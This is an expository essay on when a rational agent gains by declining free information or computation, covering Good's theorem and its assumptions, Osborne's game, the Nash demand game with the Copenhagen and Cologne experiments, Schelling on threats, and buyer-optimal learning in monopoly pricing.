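# When a rational agent should prefer not to know or not to compute

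## Why free information normally cannot hurt

In standard decision theory, an agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a number, called a utility, to each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by those probabilities, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning it minus the expected utility of deciding without it, both judged before learning. This value is never negative for a lone agent who reasons well and can learn for free. Yet game theorists and philosophers have described situations in which an agent with no weakness of character or judgement should still turn down a free fact or decline to do a free calculation. The question is how those situations differ from the standard case.

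*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells an example from a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. A photographer must decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only in fine weather. Suppose a neighbour offers him a free weather forecast. The forecast may be wrong and send him out into the rain, but averaged over everything the neighbour might tell him, he cannot expect to do worse by listening. He hears the forecast before he decides, knows roughly how far to trust it, and can do what he would have done anyway if it isn't useful.

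### The theorem and its proof

The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on much evidence to one based on little. A horse may have one chance of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and a different chance relative to that fact and much other evidence. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, both figures are correct, and it is unclear why a gambler should use the second. Good answered that the gambler expects to do at least as well by using it.

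The proof, in the form Torsell gives it, runs as follows. Write Hᵢ for the possible states, Aⱼ for the available acts, and uᵢⱼ for the utility of act Aⱼ in state Hᵢ. An agent that decides at once takes the best act by its present probabilities and expects

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Now let the agent first make an observation with possible results Eₖ. After result Eₖ it has the probabilities P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) and takes whichever act is best by those. Beforehand it does not know which result will come, so it weights each by its probability and expects

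Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

Since P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) = P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), both expressions can be written using the same terms. Let g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ, the part of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. Deciding at once is then worth maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j), and deciding after the observation is worth Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). The only difference is whether the agent chooses one act for all the results or chooses an act for each result separately.

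Let A\* be the act the agent would have taken in ignorance. Whatever the observation shows, A\* is still available, so the best act given each result does at least as well as A\*. Averaging over the results gives the theorem that the expected maximum is at least the maximum expectation. The two are equal only if A\* remains a best act after every result that has some chance of occurring. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the reason given by Leonard Savage, who proved a version of the theorem in 1954: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

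*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example in which an investor can buy a bond or a stock. The bond yields a utility of 1 for certain. The stock yields 3 in a good state, which has probability 2/3, and −4 in a bad state, which has probability 1/3. Without further information, the stock's expected utility is (2/3)(3) + (1/3)(−4) = 2/3, so the investor buys the bond and gets 1. If she can learn the state first, she buys the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an expected utility of (2/3)(3) + (1/3)(1) = 7/3. The information therefore raises her expected utility by 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

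Imperfect information is worth less, though never less than zero. Suppose an analyst names the true state 80 per cent of the time. He will name the good state with probability 0.6, and the investor will then put the chance of the good state at 8/9 and buy the stock, for an expected 20/9. Otherwise she keeps the bond. Her expected payoff is 0.6 × 20/9 + 0.4 × 1, or about 1.73, so the report is worth about 0.73. She can still end up worse off, because with probability 1/15 the analyst wrongly names the good state and she loses 4 when the bond would have earned her 1. The theorem covers only her expected payoff before she sees the report. If the analyst is right only 55 per cent of the time, a favourable report raises the probability of the good state to about 0.71, just short of the 5/7 needed to make the stock the better buy. The report then changes her beliefs but is worth nothing, because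 she keeps the bond either way.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed this with a graph decades before Good. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a manuscript note from the 1920s, he plotted the expected utility of the best act against the probability p of some unknown proposition. For the investor, this utility is the larger of 1 and 7p − 4, so the curve is flat while the bond is best and then rises steeply. Such a curve can bend upwards but never downwards. Learning something replaces the present p with a gamble between a higher and a lower value that average out to p, and the expected utility of that gamble lies on the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the curve. The line is never below the curve, and the vertical gap between them at p is the value of the information. At p = 2/3 the investor's curve is at 1 and the line between its two ends is at 7/3,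 which gives the 4/3 again. Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust her acts continuously, and in that setting any relevant information has some value. The investor has only two acts to choose from, so a weak report may not change her choice, in which case it is worth nothing to her.

Others reached the result after Ramsey and before Good. Hosiasson had a related argument in 1931, and Good acknowledged Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) treats the value of sampling, and a textbook by Dennis Lindley. Good also extended the argument to records an agent already has. Consulting them is an observation, so it is worth consulting them all if doing so is nearly free.

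### What the proof assumes

The argument from copying is so short that its conditions are easy to miss. Skyrms spelled out several of them in *The Value of Knowledge*, and later work has tested each. Six conditions matter here.

- Learning is free, in money, time and effort. Skyrms points to a trap in this condition: an agent that can always postpone its decision, always has one more free fact to collect and always collects it will never act at all.
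- The agent has a single probability for each state. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that ignoring information can be better for an agent whose uncertainty takes the form of a whole set of probability measures.
- The agent will update correctly on what it learns, and knows that it will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to plant a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of each experimental result. He should not want to see results. (An agent merely unsure of its own updating may also have to refuse free information, as Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues.)
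- The agent's preferences stay the same, and it will still choose the best act by them. Skyrms's example of failure is a compulsive loser, who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act. The value of evidence can fail as well, as Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, notes, for agents that follow some rule other than maximising expected utility.
- The agent attaches no utility to its own beliefs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would name the villain and leave her preferring the biography. Whoever the villain is, it is the knowing that spoils the book.
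- The choice to learn leaves alone the facts that decide the payoff.

An agent is ideal here if it maximises expected utility, updates correctly and has no feelings about its own beliefs. Where computing is at issue, an ideal agent is one that reasons well within limited computing power. Such an agent is never worse off for getting free information because of any fault of its own. It can still be worse off under act-state dependence, where the choice to learn changes the probability of the facts that determine the payoff.

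Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to show how a test can answer a question reliably but destroy the thing being tested. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry. Finally, Abbott asks whether Costello is sure, and Costello says yes, because he lit the match a little while ago to check.

In that case, looking does as much damage as it could. Usually looking does some harm and some good, and the agent has to weigh one against the other. Suppose the photographer now wants a picture of a rare bird at its nest. If nobody goes near the nest beforehand, the bird will be there at noon with probability 0.75. He can walk up to the hedge in the morning and find out for certain whether it will be there, but his visit may frighten the bird off, which lowers the probability to 0.60. Setting up his camera at the nest is worth 10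 if the bird comes and 0 if it does not. Photographing the village church is worth 2 either way.

If he sets up at the nest without looking, he expects 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. Looking first lowers the probability to 0.60, so he then expects 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 2 = 6.8, and the visit has a value of −0.7. The scare contributes −1.5 by lowering the expected value of waiting at the nest from 7.5 to 6, and knowing when to go to the church instead adds 0.8. If he mistakenly kept the probability at 0.75, he would expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 after looking and would value the visit at 0.5.

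Being free to ignore what he saw does not help the photographer. If he goes to the hedge and then sets up at the nest regardless of the answer, he gets 6 instead of 7.5. Going to the hedge first has changed the prospects of setting up at the nest, and the proof needs them to stay the same. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow, who think Good's theorem may be false, propose narrower advice than "look before you leap". They say that an agent should make his act depend on the answer to a question, and should look only when looking is a way to do this. The photographer gains 0.8 by making his act depend on the answer, but loses 1.5 because of the particular way he does it.

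### When another player knows that you know

Unlike birds and matches, which react to being handled, people can react merely to knowing that someone is informed. Act-state dependence is therefore far more common when there are other players than when there is only nature. A game from Martin Osborne's game theory textbook has become the standard example in discussions of Good's theorem, and Wheeler sets it out in full.

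There are two states, ω₁ and ω₂, each with probability 1/2. A row player chooses T or B, and a column player chooses L, M or R at the same time. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's, where ε is a number between 0 and 1/2.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ω₁, T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| State ω₁, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State ω₂, T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
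| State ω₂, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If the row player chooses B, M and R each give the column player 3 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1.5, while L gives her 2 for certain. If he chooses T, her payoffs are all multiplied by ε. So L is her best choice whatever he does. He can work this out, and against L he prefers B, which gives him 2, to T, which gives him 1. Both players end up with 2.

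Now suppose that the column player learns the state, and the row player knows that she has learned it but not what she found. Whatever he does, her best choice is R in ω₁ and M in ω₂, so she will never play L. He would then get 0 for certain from B, so he switches to T and gets 1. She gets 3ε, which is below 1.5. With ε at 0.1, free and perfectly accurate information has reduced her payoff from 2 to 0.3. The row player's payoff has also fallen, from 2 to 1. *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of lecture slides for a SIPTA summer school, therefore presents the game as one in which both players prefer her not to know the state, provided that he would otherwise know she had learned it.

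The effect depends entirely on the proviso. To show this, the table gives the column player's payoff for each combination of what she knows and what the row player believes she knows.

| | He believes she is ignorant (plays B) | He believes she is informed (plays T) |
|---|---|---|
| She is ignorant (plays L) | 2 | 2ε |
| She is informed (plays R or M) | 3 | 3ε |

In each column, his act is fixed, so Good's theorem holds and knowledge raises her payoff by half. In each row, his reaction to believing that she is informed multiplies her payoff by ε. If she could learn the state in complete secrecy, she would get 3 instead of 2, at his expense. If he wrongly believed she was informed, she would get 2ε, her lowest payoff, without having learned anything.

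He also doesn't need to be certain that she is informed. If he gives probability q to her being informed, B is worth 2(1 − q) to him and T is worth 1, so he abandons B once q exceeds one half. If q is below one half, he stays with B, and his suspicion does not harm her.

Only observed ignorance, which the other party knows about, helps her here. Whatever he plays, she does better informed than ignorant, so if she could look unobserved, he should expect her to have looked, and he will play T. Learning the state and promising to play L as before would not be enough either. Once she knows that the state is ω₁, R gives her a higher payoff than L whatever he does, and he knows this, so the promise alone isn't credible. With ε at 0.1, she should be willing to give up as much as 1.7 for a visible and binding way of keeping the information from herself.

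Wheeler presents the game alongside George Akerlof's study of the used-car market, where buyers stay away because they know the dealer knows which cars are bad. The usual remedy is to inform the buyers through certificates and warranties. Osborne's game suggests that having a dealer who demonstrably knows no more than the buyers would also work.

The hidden fact may also be the other player's move. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses the textbook case of two firms that make the same good. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, and the first firm knows that it will, the first makes 6 units. The second firm's best response is to make 3, so it earns 9 while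 the first earns 18. The second firm would like to ignore what it has seen and make 4 regardless, but as Bertschinger and colleagues stress, it cannot do so credibly, because once the first firm has made 6, making 4 instead of 3 lowers the second firm's profit. If the second firm had looked without the first firm knowing, it would have seen an output of 4, made 4 itself and earned 16 as before.

Osborne distinguished one-person decisions, where more information cannot hurt because one can ignore it, from games, where it can. This distinction is not quite right, because information can hurt the photographer even though he has no opponent. The copying argument works only if the world responds to the agent's act and not to its learning. Other players are the most likely to break that condition, either by watching the agent learn or by forecasting what it will do, as the predictors in some philosophers'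 puzzles do.

### Not worth computing, and better not computed

Agents often decline to learn something simply because finding out takes effort. Halpern and Pass describe a bet in which an agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a given number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Without a computer, many people would pass unless the number was easy. In Halpern and Pass's model of such cases, the agent chooses among algorithms, and its utility depends on the payoff and on the algorithm's running time or some other measure of complexity. An agent that passes has judged that the expected gain from calculating is too small to justify the effort.

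An agent that declines to compute an answer to save itself trouble has not shown that the answer would hurt it. To distinguish the two cases, suppose the answer were available without any effort. This agent would accept it. The column player in Osborne's game would refuse it if the row player were watching, and might even pay to have it withheld. The information has negative value only for her, since the first agent would benefit from it but not enough to justify the effort of getting it.

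Halpern and Pass's figures illustrate this. In a scaled-down version of the primality problem, a correct answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and using an algorithm that overruns a time limit loses 10. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, an agent with no good method can expect little more than 1, and learning of a fast and reliable algorithm is worth close to 9. If the number is chosen at random from those below 2⁴⁰, nearly every candidate is composite, so a blind "not prime" already earns close to 10 and the algorithm adds little. Its value is not below zero in either case. The same holds for evidence that takes effort to absorb. If each report takes a little effort to read, an agent will stop after a certain number and disregard the rest. It would not object to knowing what the unread reports contain, though its behavior can look closed-minded from outside.

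Preferring not to compute makes sense only for an agent with logical uncertainty, that is, uncertainty about a fact that computation alone would settle. Ordinary probability theory gives probability 1 to every truth of logic and mathematics, so an agent that met this standard would already know whether any given number is prime, whether or not it calculated. Halpern and Pass model logical uncertainty by adding "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime, so that a limited agent can spread its probability over both answers. They also show why the usual measure of the value of information is inadequate for such an agent. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000 and opens to a combination of 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations. The first 20 digits carry no information about the secret itself, so the usual measure gives them no value,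 but learning them raises the agent's expected winnings from about $1 to the full $1,000,000.

Skyrms shows that Good's theorem extends to limited agents, and covers thinking as well as observation, provided that the agent trusts the process. This means that, on the supposition that its probability for some claim will be x after the thinking, its probability for the claim now is x. Ulysses fails this condition with the Sirens because he expects their song to persuade him that the rocks are harmless and does not now take that future opinion as a guide. An agent about to do arithmetic honestly meets the condition, and if the arithmetic is free, it expects to do at least as well by doing it as by skipping it. The calculation also cannot disturb its subject in the way the photographer disturbed the bird, because a number is prime or composite whether or not anyone works it out. If computing harms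 such an agent, the harm must come from outside the arithmetic, for instance from another party whose conduct depends on what the agent computes.

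## A bargainer who refuses to see the other side's demand

Bargaining offers a simple example of how one party's behavior can depend on what another will learn. Two players have 10 units of money to divide, and each claims a whole number of units. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both players get what they claimed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Economists call this the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash, who studied it in 1953.

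Suppose that one player claims first and the other sees her claim before making his own. If she claims 9, he can take 1 or get nothing, so he takes 1. She can work this out, so she claims 9, and he ends up with a tenth of the money despite having perfect information. (If she claimed all 10, he would get nothing whatever he did, so she could not count on him to claim nothing.)

Now suppose he can refuse to see her claim, and she knows he has refused. He still moves second, but he can no longer fit his claim to hers, so the game is the same as one in which both players claim at once. If each expects the other to claim 5, each does best to claim 5. Refusing to look then raises his payoff from 1 to 5, so seeing her claim is worth 1 − 5 = −4 to him.

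That figure depends on what the players expect of each other. When both claim at once, every pair of claims that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, since neither player could do better by changing only his or her own claim. An even split is an equilibrium, and so is 9 for her and 1 for him. Both players claiming all 10 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium. The rules do not favour any of these, so refusing to look helps him only if the players have a reason to expect a division that gives him more than 1. The usual reason is that the even split stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used the term "focal point" for an outcome on which people can converge because each expects the others to notice it too.

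He can gain by refusing to look even if he isn't sure that she will think of the even split. Suppose that once she knows he isn't looking, she claims 5 with probability p and 9 otherwise. Claiming 5 then earns him 5p on average, while claiming 1 earns him 1 for certain. Refusing to look therefore earns him more than looking if p is above one fifth. Otherwise, he can claim 1 and do as well as he would by looking.

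As in Osborne's game, she must also know that he has not looked. If she cannot tell whether he looked, she should expect that he did, and she claims 9. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, show that when agents can publicly refuse to view their signals, a designer who supplies those signals without allowing for refusal may get outcomes far from the intended ones, even when the aim is to make the agents as well off as possible.

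### Second movers in Copenhagen

Refusing free information seems perverse, so people might fail to do it even when it would benefit them. Poulsen and Roos tested this with 254 subjects at the University of Copenhagen (*Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, 2009). In each of 15 periods, pairs divided 100 points, worth about $3.60. Subjects remained first or second movers throughout and were paired at random each period. After each period, both players learned the two claims, whether the second mover had looked at the first mover's claim, and what they had earned.

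In the main treatment, which had 72 subjects, the second mover decided irrevocably whether he would see the first mover's claim, and she learned his decision before making the claim. Another 44 subjects played a version in which he made the same decision but she did not learn it. For 64 subjects, the second mover decided only after she had made her claim. The remaining 74 played a benchmark game in which he always saw the claim. The theory predicts that second movers will refuse to look if the first mover will learn of the refusal before making her claim, and will look otherwise.

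At the start of the main treatment, fewer than 40 per cent of second movers refused to look. The share rose by about 3.5 percentage points per period and ended above 85 per cent, averaging 70.7 per cent over the whole experiment. Where the first mover could not know whether the second mover had looked, refusals averaged 18.2 per cent if he decided before her claim and 11.2 per cent if he decided after it. Most of these subjects correctly chose to look from the beginning, so they learned to take useful information much faster than others learned to avoid harmful information. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier draft on the same experiment, suggests that people start out believing that information is good, because in everyday decisions it usually is. Experience weakened this belief, and the more a second mover had earned on average from refusing, the more likely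 he was to refuse again.

The even split was as focal as the theory assumes. When the second mover refused to look in the main treatment, first movers claimed exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases, and second movers claimed exactly 50 in 337. When the second mover looked, first movers claimed 63.3 on average. The table gives the second movers' average earnings in points.

| | He looked | He did not look |
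|---|---|---|
| She knew his decision before claiming | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| He decided before her claim, but she did not know | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| He decided after her claim | 34.6 | 25.9 |
| Benchmark: he always saw the claim | 34.6 | – |

Second movers who looked at the demand earned about 15 points less than those who didn't when the first mover knew whether they had looked, and about 12 points more when the first mover didn't know. The subjects chose whether to look, and in the main treatment they looked mostly in the early periods, so inexperience may account for some of the loss. The reversal still fits the theory well, because second movers who secretly chose not to look faced the same high claims as everyone else and often claimed too much.

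The theory explains the source of the gain less well. In the game with ideal agents, whatever the second mover gains by not looking comes from the first mover. In Copenhagen, first movers in the main treatment earned 45.9 points on average when the second mover looked and 46.1 when he did not, so they lost nothing by his refusal. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have collapsed. Pairs agreed in 356 of 382 encounters when the second mover had not looked, but in only 120 of 158 when he had, because second movers who saw a high claim often prevented a deal by claiming more than was left. In the benchmark game, about 22 per cent of them did this when they faced a claim of 65, and 70 per cent did it when they faced a claim of 80. An ideal agent who cared only about money would have taken the remaining 20. First movers who feared such reactions claimed about 60 points instead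 of 99, so looking reduced these subjects' earnings much less than it would reduce those of an agent known to accept whatever is left.

### Not knowing what an offer is worth to the other side

A bargainer may also not know how her offer affects the other party. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) studied this with 592 participants in Cologne, who each played once. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder accepted or rejected the chosen one. If the responder rejected it, both got nothing. Option A always paid the proposer more than option B, and a random draw with even odds decided whether A was also better for the responder. In the unfavourable case, A gave the proposer €6 and the responder only €1, while B paid both nearly the same. The responder always knew which case had occurred.

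When the proposer knew it too, 11 of 16 responders in the unfavourable case were willing to accept A, compared with 15 of 16 when the proposer had no way of knowing. At those rates, offering A in the unfavourable case was worth about €4.10 to an informed proposer and €5.60 to an uninformed one.

Conrads and Irlenbusch expected responders to be less forgiving towards a proposer who could have found out for free but chose not to. In the treatment that tested this, 7 of 12 responders accepted the unfavourable offer from a deliberately ignorant proposer, compared with 14 of 35 who accepted it from one who had looked. Another treatment made the proposer's attempt to find out fail half the time, so the responder could not tell bad luck from deliberate ignorance. In that treatment, 21 of 31 responders accepted the offer from an ignorant proposer, and 8 of 20 accepted it from an informed one.

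The experiment's results fit Schelling's view of ignorance as a strength but are too weak to confirm it, although the published version, *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013), says they do. All three comparisons point the same way, but the groups are small and no difference in acceptance is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For deliberate ignorance with no excuse, the p-value is 0.33, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

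The mechanism also differs from the one in the demand game. The proposer's ignorance helps her here because people resent a mean offer less if she may not have known it was mean. She could still be an ideal agent, since she is only allowing for the responder's feelings. But her ignorance would not help her against another ideal agent who cared only about money, because such a responder would accept €1 from anyone.

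Ignorance does not generally help in bargaining. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which bargainers made lower offers when they knew their opponents were unaware of the size of the sum to be divided. An uninformed player cannot tell whether an offer is fair, and the other side takes advantage of this.

### Threats that do not arrive

A claim of 9 works much like a threat, since it leaves the other player to choose between a bad deal and a worse outcome for both. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) applies the same reasoning to explicit threats that the threatener would rather not carry out, such as a threat to start a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener gains only if the other party gives in, and the other party can give in only if he receives and understands the threat. A kidnapper, for instance, cannot collect a ransom if he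 cannot communicate with the victim's friends or relatives. Schelling suggested, as a "perhaps impractical" measure, a law that would confine all the friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, in the hope of making kidnapping unprofitable.

A threat may not work if its target receives only part of the message. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions a witness whom criminals want to frighten into giving false testimony. If the police hold him where nobody can reach him, he may well guess that someone will punish him for saying the wrong thing, but he will not know what he is supposed to say.

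In a hypothetical case, an extortionist demands 4 from a victim and commits himself to doing damage unless he gets the money. The damage would cost the victim 8 and the extortionist 1. A victim who hears the threat does best to pay, and loses 4. If the extortionist knows that the victim cannot hear the threat, he expects to get no money and lose 1 doing the damage, so he makes no threat and the victim loses nothing.

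The victim does worst when he is out of reach and the extortionist does not know it. The extortionist then makes the threat, receives no money and does the damage. The victim loses 8, twice what he would have lost by hearing the threat and paying. If the extortionist puts the probability that the threat arrives at r, his expected gain from threatening is 4r − (1 − r) = 5r − 1, so he will threaten whenever r is above one fifth. The victim is therefore safe only if the extortionist is at least 80 per cent sure that the threat will not arrive.

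Schelling drew practical advice from this problem. Soldiers facing a riotous mob are harder to intimidate if they are strangers to the town, but the mob must also see that its threats have no effect. He therefore recommended that the soldiers avoid eye contact, not blush at jeers, and act as if they could not tell one rioter from another.

The victim's timing also matters, because becoming unreachable after the extortionist has committed himself can only turn a loss of 4 into a loss of 8. Schelling wrote that being out of town does no good "when the messenger arrives with the committed threat."

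### When both sides are out of reach

If being unreachable is an advantage, both sides may try to become unreachable. Schelling's example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, in a society where adding "cross my heart" to an offer makes it binding. If the buyer is the first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or refuse, and does better to accept. But if they bargain by post, the buyer may sign a binding letter for $16,000 while a binding letter for $19,000 is on its way from the seller. The sale then fails, though both would have preferred one. A party who cannot receive letters has an advantage, as long as the other party knows this, because no letter can deter him from committing himself. He loses the advantage if the other party is unreachable too, because then neither can give way in response to the other's commitment.

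If the second mover in the demand game refuses to look, neither player knows the other's claim, since the first mover never sees the second's. In one bad equilibrium, each player claims 9 with probability 8/9 and 1 with probability 1/9. Against this strategy, claiming 9 earns 9 × 1/9 = 1 on average, claiming 1 earns 1 for certain, and every other claim earns less. Both players claim 9, and so get nothing, about 79 per cent of the time. The second mover's expected payoff is 1, the same as if he had looked, while the first mover's falls from 9 to 1.

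Real bargainers seem to avoid such collisions by falling back on the even split. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena divide €12 over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In one treatment, both players bound themselves to a minimum share before either knew the other's choice. The responders' minimums converged on an even split, many proposers also committed to one, and by the late rounds the pairs were wasting almost none of the money. This is reassuring for symmetrical divisions of cash between students, but the parties in Schelling's house sale have no such obvious number to agree on, because neither may know what the house is worth to the other.

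### Refusing to give in without refusing to know

A bargainer could protect himself from high demands by looking at them and turning them down. In the demand game, the second mover might claim 5 if the first mover claims more than 5, and otherwise take whatever she leaves. If she believes he will stick to this policy, she does best to claim 5. The policy is never worse for him than refusing to look and claiming 5, and it is sometimes better. If she mistakenly claims only 3, for example, he gets 7 instead of 5.

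He could also announce that he will claim 9 whatever she does. If she believes him, she does best to claim 1. Refusing to look cannot achieve this by itself, because it stops him from reacting to her claim but leaves her not knowing what he will claim. A policy of refusal that she believes therefore gives him everything that ignorance does and possibly much more, and it does not depend on both players thinking of the same division.

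It is hard to make her believe that he will stick to this policy. Once she has claimed 9, he can take 1 or refuse and get nothing, so a second mover who cares only about money will abandon the policy unless something binds him to it. The extortionist's victim has the same problem, since once the threat has reached him he loses 4 by paying and 8 by refusing. If the extortionist expects him to pay, refusing leaves him as badly off as the victim who was secretly out of reach. A policy of refusing threats therefore works only if the extortionist can see it and the victim is bound to it. Someone who has visibly missed the message needs nothing to bind him, because he has no opportunity to give in.

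Schelling collected devices that bind people in this way while leaving them free to listen. Police departments issued numbered traffic tickets that could not be erased, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer give way. Another device is to send an agent whose pay depends on the result. Poulsen describes an ultimatum bargaining experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which responders received 39.2 per cent of the money when they bargained for themselves and 48.8 per cent when they used a delegate whose pay scheme the proposer could see.

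Chlaß and Miettinen tested binding refusal directly. In another of their treatments, only the responder could announce a minimum in advance, and the rules made it impossible to accept less. Since the proposer would get €2 if there was no deal, a responder who cared only about money should have demanded €10. None did. Across this treatment and the one in which both sides could commit, responders' minimums averaged about €6.40, slightly more than half. These responders had a much stronger bargaining position than the second movers in Copenhagen but used it to get roughly the same division. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the responders' restraint. Agents without such concerns would presumably demand much more, which would make binding refusal more valuable to the side that has it and more dangerous if both sides do.

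When the rules do not enforce commitments, people often commit themselves too weakly. Chlaß and Miettinen report a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Many chose a penalty too small to make refusing a lower offer worthwhile, and proposers conceded more to responders whose commitments were credible. A bargainer who can set a large enough penalty does not need to avoid hearing demands. Ignorance is more useful to one who cannot, as long as he can show the other side that he has not heard their demand.

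## A buyer who does not find out what the good is worth to her

A seller who names a fixed price is like the first mover in the demand game, because the buyer can only accept or refuse. The second mover in that game gained by not seeing the demand. A buyer has to see the price, but she may gain by not knowing exactly what the good is worth to her.

*Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) studies a seller with one object and one possible buyer. The object is worth nothing to the seller, and its value to the buyer, v, is between 0 and 1. She gets a free signal about v, for instance from customer reviews. The seller knows how informative the signal is but not what she learned from it. He names one price p, and she buys if her estimate of v is at least p. A sale gives her v − p and him p, and without a sale both get nothing.

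Suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. If she learns v exactly, she buys at price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) on average and does best to charge 0.5. She then buys half the time and gains 0.25 on average when she does, so her expected gain is 0.125. If she learns nothing, her estimate of v is 0.5. The seller again charges 0.5, and she buys but expects to gain nothing.

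A partial signal can leave the buyer better off than full information or none. Suppose she learns only whether v is above or below 0.618. Her estimate of v is then 0.809 if it is above and 0.309 if it is below. The seller earns 0.309 on average whether he charges 0.309 and always sells or charges 0.809 and sells with probability 0.382. If he chooses the lower price, her expected gain is 0.5 − 0.309 = 0.191. The best possible signal for her, which Roesler and Szentes derive, lowers the price to about 0.204.

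| What the buyer learns | Price | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly what the object is worth | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Whether it is worth more than 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.191 |
| The best signal | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.296 |

For a buyer who would otherwise have the best signal, learning everything is therefore worth 0.125 − 0.296, or about −0.17. She should turn down the rest of the information even though it is free. But she should not want to be completely ignorant, because that is the worst case for her and the best for the seller.

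### Why the best signal leaves the seller indifferent

The seller will charge a low price q only if no higher price earns him more. If he always sells at q, he earns q, so the buyer's estimate can reach any higher price s with probability at most q/s. The price she pays will be her lowest estimate, so within that limit she wants high estimates to be as common as possible. Her estimates must average 0.5, since a signal cannot change what the object is worth on average, and the more often they are high, the lower the lowest one can be.

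The best signal therefore meets the limit at every price s from q up to some maximum B. Her estimate is at least s with probability q/s, so the seller earns q at any price in that range. Economists call this unit-elastic demand, because a small percentage rise in the price reduces sales by the same percentage. Her average estimate is q(1 + ln(B/q)), which is 0.5 when q is about 0.204 and B is about 0.87.

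Her estimates cannot be more spread out than the values they estimate. A signal cannot often put her estimate near 1, because too few objects are worth that much. If only the average mattered, she could get the price down to 0.187 by letting B rise to 1. Roesler and Szentes find the lowest q that respects the limit on spread.

The seller would earn just as much by charging 0.87, which would leave the buyer with nothing, but she can make him prefer the lowest price without relying on his goodwill. If she merges her lowest few estimates into one, her lowest estimate rises slightly above 0.204. Charging that estimate then earns him slightly more than 0.204, while any higher price earns him at most 0.204. He therefore strictly prefers the lowest price, and she gives up very little.

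Because the price equals her lowest estimate, she buys no matter what she learns. If the price were fixed at 0.204, the signal would be worth nothing to her because, like the analyst's report to the investor, it would not change her choice. All of its value comes from its effect on the price. The object is worth less than 0.204 to her about one time in five, and in those cases she loses about 0.1 on average. She cannot avoid these purchases because some better objects give her the same low estimates.

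Roesler and Szentes credit Kessler (1998), *The Value of Ignorance*, with noticing that a party to a contract can do better with imperfect information. Kessler studied an agent who may learn a relevant fact before a principal offers a contract. The contract depends on how likely the agent is to have learned the fact, and with two possible states the agent does best to leave some chance of staying ignorant. Kessler concludes that the agent will therefore not be perfectly informed in any equilibrium, even if information costs nothing. Kessler's agent chose only a probability of learning, whereas Roesler and Szentes found the best signal of any kind.

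### If the seller cannot see how much she has learned

A buyer who expects a price of 0.204 could gain about 0.02 on average by secretly finding out what the object is worth, because she could then refuse to buy it when it is worth less than the price. A seller who cannot observe what kind of signal she has must take this into account. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) analyses this version, in which the seller sets a price without seeing which signal the buyer has chosen.

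When learning is free, their game has many equilibria, and for value distributions like this one the buyer and the seller rank them the same way. In the best equilibrium, she learns everything, the price is 0.5, and her expected gain is 0.125. In the worst, she uses the same unit-elastic signal that was best for her before, but the price is about 0.715 and her expected gain is about 0.04.

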